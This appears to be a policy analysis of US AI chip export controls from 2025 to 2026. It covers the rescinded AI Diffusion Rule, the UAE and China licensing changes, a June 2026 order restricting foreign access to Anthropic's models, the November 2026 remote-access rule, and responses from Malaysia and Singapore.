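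Open models were a much better substitute, at least for closed American models. Malaysia's trade minister said in February 2025 that DeepSeek had proved AI was no longer the monopoly of a few countries or large companies, The Edge Malaysia reported. Chip controls might slow the training of later Chinese models, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Developers still need chips to run an open model, and many have to get them from abroad. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) warns that relying on North American and Chinese companies for both compute and open models usually brings copyright and privacy restrictions, which limit what researchers in poorer countries can build.

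The rule would probably have held back India, Malaysia, Brazil and perhaps the Gulf states. The argument that it would have entrenched poverty in countries like Malawi is weak, because they were short of money, electricity and internet connections long before export licences were a constraint.

### Renting from abroad

Some critics would object to the divide even if everyone could rent as much computing power as they wanted. *LLM Harms* (2025) cites a body of work from the Global South that uses the term "digital colonialism" for an arrangement in which southern countries send training data north and rent computing power from there at premium prices.

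A country that rents also depends on a foreign government's permission, and hosting the data centre on its own soil only partly solves this. The Atlantic Council explains that US export jurisdiction generally follows the technology and the company regardless of where the server is, so a broad enough order could reach an American company's data centre in Nairobi. In June 2026, BIS directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, as Graylin and Rosenwasser describe. Deccan Chronicle's *US Assures India AI Access Won't Be Cut Off* reports that, according to India's top technology official, the United States promised not to cut off AI access once provided, which suggests that India did not feel secure in its access.

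The AI Diffusion Rule would have worsened this dependence in the middle tier, where renting from a global validated end user would often have been the quickest way to get a lot of computing power. Defenders replied that the security conditions made wider exports possible. Carnegie Endowment (2025) explained in January that a company such as G42 could have been exempt from its country's allocation if it became a national validated end user. That status would also have required it to promise not to use the chips for abuses such as mass surveillance.

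The reply is strong for the Emirates, where sellers had needed a licence since 2023 and the US government had been slow to grant them. It is much weaker for India and Malaysia, where local companies could already buy chips without conditions. For them, the rule would only have restricted access to chips and then offered to restore part of it.

### The withdrawal

In February 2025, CSIS thought the Trump administration would probably keep the rule and expand it, since it gave Washington so much leverage. On 13 May, two days before exporters had to comply, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (BIS, 2025) said the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries "by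 downgrading them to second-tier status". Poor countries' access to computing power was not among the reasons given. The Poles and the Swiss had been making much the same objection to second-tier status since January.

The day it announced the rule's withdrawal, BIS also issued guidance on the risks of using advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's Ascend series, and of letting Chinese companies train models on American chips. Middle-tier countries no longer faced the caps, but the main alternative to Nvidia's chips had become legally riskier to use.

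The rule legally remained in place after the announcement, because a press release cannot amend a regulation. BIS said only that it planned to publish a formal rescission and, later, a replacement. Baker McKenzie, a law firm, noted that BIS did not say when the replacement would come or what it would contain. Enforcement changed immediately, because Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, instructed his officials not to apply the rule. An exporter who shipped 60,000 H100s to an ordinary Indian buyer that June without a licence would have broken the regulation as written, but BIS had said it would not act.

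In practice, exporters went back to the licence requirements of 2022 to 2024. The caps, the list of 18 partners and the control on model weights stayed in the regulations after the announcement, so BIS could in principle have resumed enforcing them by withdrawing Kessler's instruction. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) points out that even a formal repeal would have left BIS free to write another such rule, because its powers come from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which the withdrawal did not change.

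## Chip deals, model restrictions and new licence requirements, May 2025 to December 2026

BIS took eighteen months to publish the formal rescission it had promised in May 2025. Meanwhile, the US government decided access country by country, and sometimes company by company. It offered the United Arab Emirates chips without licences and let China apply for chips that BIS had been refusing. In June 2026 it briefly cut foreigners off from two of the most capable American models.

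The 2024 rules continued to apply to most countries, but one part had become unclear. Since 2023, sellers had needed a licence to supply advanced chips to Chinese companies' subsidiaries anywhere in the world. When the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, exporters could wonder whether they still needed a licence to supply, for example, a Chinese company's data centre in Malaysia. BIS (2026) confirmed in guidance on 31 May 2026 that they did, because the 2023 requirement had never depended on the AI Diffusion Rule. *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026) attributes the ambiguity, which had lasted a year, to the rollback.

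### Licence-free chips for the Emirates

In May 2025, the month BIS abandoned the AI Diffusion Rule, the United States and the United Arab Emirates agreed on a framework for AI cooperation. BIS wrote the chip part into its regulations on 10 July 2026, in the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*. Sellers had needed licences for the Emirates because the country was in group D:4, for missile proliferation. The July rule moved it to group A:5, which is for close partners. Under BIS's enforcement policy, that move would have removed the licence requirement for every ordinary buyer in the country, so BIS kept the requirement for chips and exempted a list of approved buyers.

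The list covers Emirati government agencies, including the armed forces, and two Emirati AI companies, G42 and Core42. It also covers eight American companies and their subsidiaries: Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle and xAI. State-owned corporations and government contractors still need licences unless BIS approves them separately. The rule sets no limit on quantity, whereas the AI Diffusion Rule would have let G42 import no more than about 40,000 H100s as a national validated end user in early 2025, and only after a demanding security review.

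The exemption for G42 and Core42 expires on 6 April 2027, and they will have to apply again unless they have become US companies by then. This condition is awkward for the UAE, which wants its own AI industry.

BIS justified the favourable treatment mainly by citing the US alliance with the Emirates. It pointed to their help against Iran, their investments of more than $1 trillion in the United States, and their export control system, which American officials in the country help to monitor. Few countries could offer anything similar. Kenya could not, but it did not need to, since a Kenyan company could already buy the same chips without a licence. The deal mattered to other rich states that needed licences, such as Saudi Arabia, because it gave them some idea of what the United States might expect in return for similar treatment.

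### The H200 and China

BIS had also relaxed its policy towards China, the main target of the controls. Until January 2026, it presumed that it would refuse licences to export advanced AI chips there. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a total memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. Nvidia's H200, which matches the H100's arithmetic speed and has more memory, is within both limits.

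The exporter must show that sales to China will not delay American orders or take factory capacity away from them. The buyer must screen the people who use the chips remotely, and an independent American laboratory must test a sample of the chips in the United States. Only exports from the United States qualify, so an H200 made in Taiwan must be shipped to the United States before it can go to China.

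Total shipments of a chip to China and Macau may not exceed 50% of the number shipped to US customers. If Nvidia had shipped 100,000 H200s to US customers, it could ship up to 50,000 to China. That is as much computing power as the AI Diffusion Rule would have allocated to India for three years. BIS can refuse applications even when shipments are well below the limit, but the old allocations still look hard to defend on security grounds. The best defence of the change is that the H200 was already a generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips, so China would continue to lag, much as BIS had once intended middle-tier countries to lag.

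The change did not apply to the other arms-embargoed countries. BIS still presumes denial for an H200 going to Haiti, Somalia or South Sudan, so a university in Port-au-Prince now faces a stricter legal test than a cloud company in Shanghai. These three countries probably have very few buyers for the chip.

BIS also kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies outside China. A Chinese developer therefore had a better chance of getting H200s for a data centre in China than for one it owned in Malaysia. It could still rent chips in a Malaysian data centre that someone else owned, and the November rule was mainly meant to limit such rentals.

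### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the Commerce Department required a licence before any foreign person could access Anthropic's two most capable models, Mythos and Fable. Anthropic switched both off for everyone, including Americans, presumably because it had no quick way to establish every user's nationality. Access to Fable abroad returned on 1 July.

The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled copies of model weights but let people use models over the internet. For a hospital in Nairobi that cannot afford its own chips, this may be the only practical way to use the best models. The June order blocked online access to the two models it covered, for partner countries as well as others. A bank in London lost access to Fable along with the hospital, although Britain was one of the 18 partners to which the AI Diffusion Rule had promised nearly unrestricted access to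 chips.

The order also departed from BIS's usual view of what counts as an export. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* that BIS had long held that no export occurs when a company keeps software on an American server and foreigners use it without downloading anything. Companies abroad therefore had good reason to think that a subscription to an American model was outside the licensing system.

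The interruption probably did little immediate harm, since it lasted less than a month and foreigners could still use other companies' models. The longer-term problem is that businesses abroad cannot plan for an order to a single company, which can arrive without notice, whereas country allocations were at least published. Owning hardware locally does not protect customers who depend on a closed model.

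### The rule of November 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. The Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). (An executive order made "super intelligence" the US government's new official term for AI.) The rule is an interim final rule, like the one it removed, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027.

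Its first main part covers data centres anywhere in the world. A seller needs a licence for advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that provides more than 12 million TPP of computing power (about 760 H100s) to companies headquartered in arms-embargoed countries or Macau, or to their subsidiaries.

Suppose a German cloud company orders 5,000 H100s. If it plans to rent 500 of them to a Chinese developer, the order needs no licence. If it plans to rent out 1,000, the seller has to apply for one, and BIS will decide case by case. If the company starts with 500 and later raises the number to 1,000, the company itself needs a licence, because the chips' use has changed. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the threshold applies across linked data centres, so the company cannot avoid it by dividing the work between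 two sites that operate as one. G42 is subject to the same control, because its July approval does not override BIS's restrictions on how buyers use chips.

The threshold is low, since 760 H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would take more than ten years to train a model with 10^26 operations. BIS evidently wants to limit smaller training runs and the everyday running of models too. But the rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose what a shopper or social media user sees. ByteDance, one of the largest tenants of Malaysia's data centres, could apparently keep using them for TikTok's feed without a licence, though not to train a large chatbot.

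Data centres already above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to keep serving these customers. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". This is a large change. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* points out that BIS had advised in 2009 and 2014 that providing computing power through the cloud was outside its regulations. Morrison Foerster call some of BIS's new statements about the legality of past arrangements "significant but contestable".

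The second part requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil. The requirement does not apply if the buyer, or its ultimate parent, is headquartered in the United States and the seller reports the transaction. The Commerce Secretary can add countries after consulting the Secretary of State or the national security adviser.

BIS also formally removed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, including the control on model weights. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept an exception for chip manufacturing and its claim to authority over foreign-made AI chips, whatever their destination. If BIS later adds a sixth country, it can rely on that claim to stop shipments there from Taiwan.

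### The case for choosing these five

BIS says the five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". The best-known case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company that buys Nvidia chips. US officials are investigating whether it helped customers get around the controls, and Malaysia is investigating its local unit, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Megaspeed denies the allegations. *Singapore studying new US rules on AI chip exports* (Garekar, 2026) includes a photograph of a large Megaspeed data centre under construction in Malaysia's Kota Tinggi district in October.

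Smuggling into China is a real problem, but Epoch AI's estimates of the total do not show how many chips went through each of the five countries. Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said in November that his government had not yet received evidence of illegal re-exports by data centre tenants in Malaysia.

Smuggling and renting also need different remedies. Licences for shipments to Malaysia make it harder to buy chips there and smuggle them out. They do little to stop a Chinese company from renting chips that stay in a data centre, so BIS also needed the data centre control. That control applies worldwide, so customers cannot avoid it by moving to another country. The five-country list could still push smugglers elsewhere, as the Carnegie Endowment warned in 2025. BIS has covered Brazil in advance, but not India or the rest of Latin America.

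### Malaysia and Singapore respond

Malaysia initially said it would cooperate. Two days after BIS released the text, Johari told data centres to comply and said the rule would give investors "clear direction", AsiaOne reported. He also wanted Washington to clarify the licensing procedure and the treatment of services to third parties, and promised to inform all 117 approved data centre projects once the requirements were clear. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data centre investment since 2021, so it has a lot to lose from a long dispute.

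The prime minister, Anwar Ibrahim, was less accommodating on 1 December. He told parliament that Malaysia would accept American conditions on American companies but would not stop companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026). He described the American condition as a requirement that US companies export the chips they make in Malaysia only to the United States. The licence requirement for the five countries instead covers chips going into Malaysia. Anwar also referred to "existing agreements", so he may have meant a separate trade commitment.

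By 6 December, Malaysian Prime Minister Anwar had sent two ministers to ask chip manufacturers about the effects of the US chip restrictions, and said that tens of thousands of jobs were at stake. The Straits Times' *Malaysian PM Anwar wants ministers to assess impact of US chip restrictions* (2026) reports that he had raised the matter with Singapore's prime minister and hoped to raise it with Indonesia's president, because a common position in ASEAN, the Southeast Asian bloc, would strengthen their case. This could unite all of the five countries except Brazil. Malaysia was still negotiating with the United States.

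Singapore was more careful, with two ministries saying in a joint statement that they were studying the details, according to AsiaOne's *US chip export control* (2026). Ang's *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (2026) quotes a government spokesperson who called the country a "trusted international business hub" and said it did not condone companies using their link with Singapore to break other countries' laws.

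Both governments have reason to be polite. BIS has said it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the export control system. Anwar mentioned that Malaysia's exports to the United States are worth 100 billion ringgit. Import restrictions could therefore affect much more than data centres.

### Who needs a licence now

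The AI Diffusion Rule would have placed roughly 150 countries under the same allocation. The rules at the end of 2026 affect fewer countries but treat them much more unevenly. The table shows the rules for a local company that wants to buy H100s.

| Buyer's country | Under the AI Diffusion Rule | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand, Brazil | Small orders free, country allocation of about 50,000 for larger ones | Licence required, no fixed cap |
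| India, Poland, Switzerland, Israel, Kenya | The same | No licence |
| Saudi Arabia, Vietnam, Kazakhstan | The same | Licence required, no fixed cap |
| United Arab Emirates | The same | No licence for approved buyers, licence for others |
| China | Presumption of denial | Case-by-case review if the exporter meets the conditions |
| Haiti, Somalia, South Sudan | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |

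India, Poland and Switzerland, which had some of the strongest reasons to object in 2025, no longer face country limits. Most poor countries are in the same position as Kenya. Local companies in Brazil also need a licence, which is important because the Oxford researchers found AI chips for rent nowhere else in South America in 2025.

Small buyers in the five countries are worse off than they would have been under the AI Diffusion Rule. A university in São Paulo could have imported up to 1,700 H100s a year with a certificate. That exception seems to have disappeared with the rest of the rule, so the university would now need a licence for even a single server. Large buyers may be better or worse off, depending on how many licences BIS grants.

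American companies have clearly gained. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let Oracle and Microsoft each place at most 7% of their computing power in Malaysia. Now either company can send as many chips there as it likes if the seller files its reports, while a Malaysian competitor has to apply for a licence and wait. Lenders and customers who dislike uncertainty will tend to prefer the American company, so the licence requirement probably increases foreign ownership of Malaysia's computing power even if BIS approves every local application. The terms for G42 also favour American ownership. A country can therefore host many more chips without gaining much more control over them.

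### Ways to depend less on Washington

Restricted states can try to own more computing power, but they mostly have to buy it from American companies. A government that orders Nvidia chips for a national data centre in Jakarta, for example, now needs a licence. Indian companies and the IndiaAI Mission can still buy chips without one. Washington has also promised not to cut off India's access to AI, but such a promise would not have kept Fable running in June.

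Chinese chips are an alternative in principle, but Huawei makes few of them, and BIS warned in May 2025 that using its Ascend chips carried legal risks. Anwar's refusal to turn away Chinese investors at least keeps that option open for Malaysia.

The November rule also makes it harder for a country to design its own chips and pay TSMC to make them. BIS presumes that certain advanced chips are meant for AI data centres, and therefore controlled, unless the manufacturer can show otherwise. There are now fewer ways to do so when the designer is in a country that needs a licence for AI chips. The aim is to stop companies in such countries from using advanced factories elsewhere without American oversight, but a Singaporean start-up with no Chinese connection may have more trouble getting its chip made.

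Open models are the cheapest way to hedge against losing access to American companies' models. Once a developer has downloaded a model's weights, no order to an American company can cut off access to it. But many of the best open models come from China, so their users depend to some extent on the Chinese government's willingness to let companies keep publishing them.

In October 2026 China proposed its own export controls on 23 AI technologies, as reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The draft rules would cover deploying restricted Chinese models overseas, but not accessing them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. They would exempt technology already released as open source and simplify licensing for other open-source exports. A Malaysian company that runs an open-source Chinese model on its own servers could therefore keep using it,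 but one that wants a private copy of a restricted model might need permission from Beijing.
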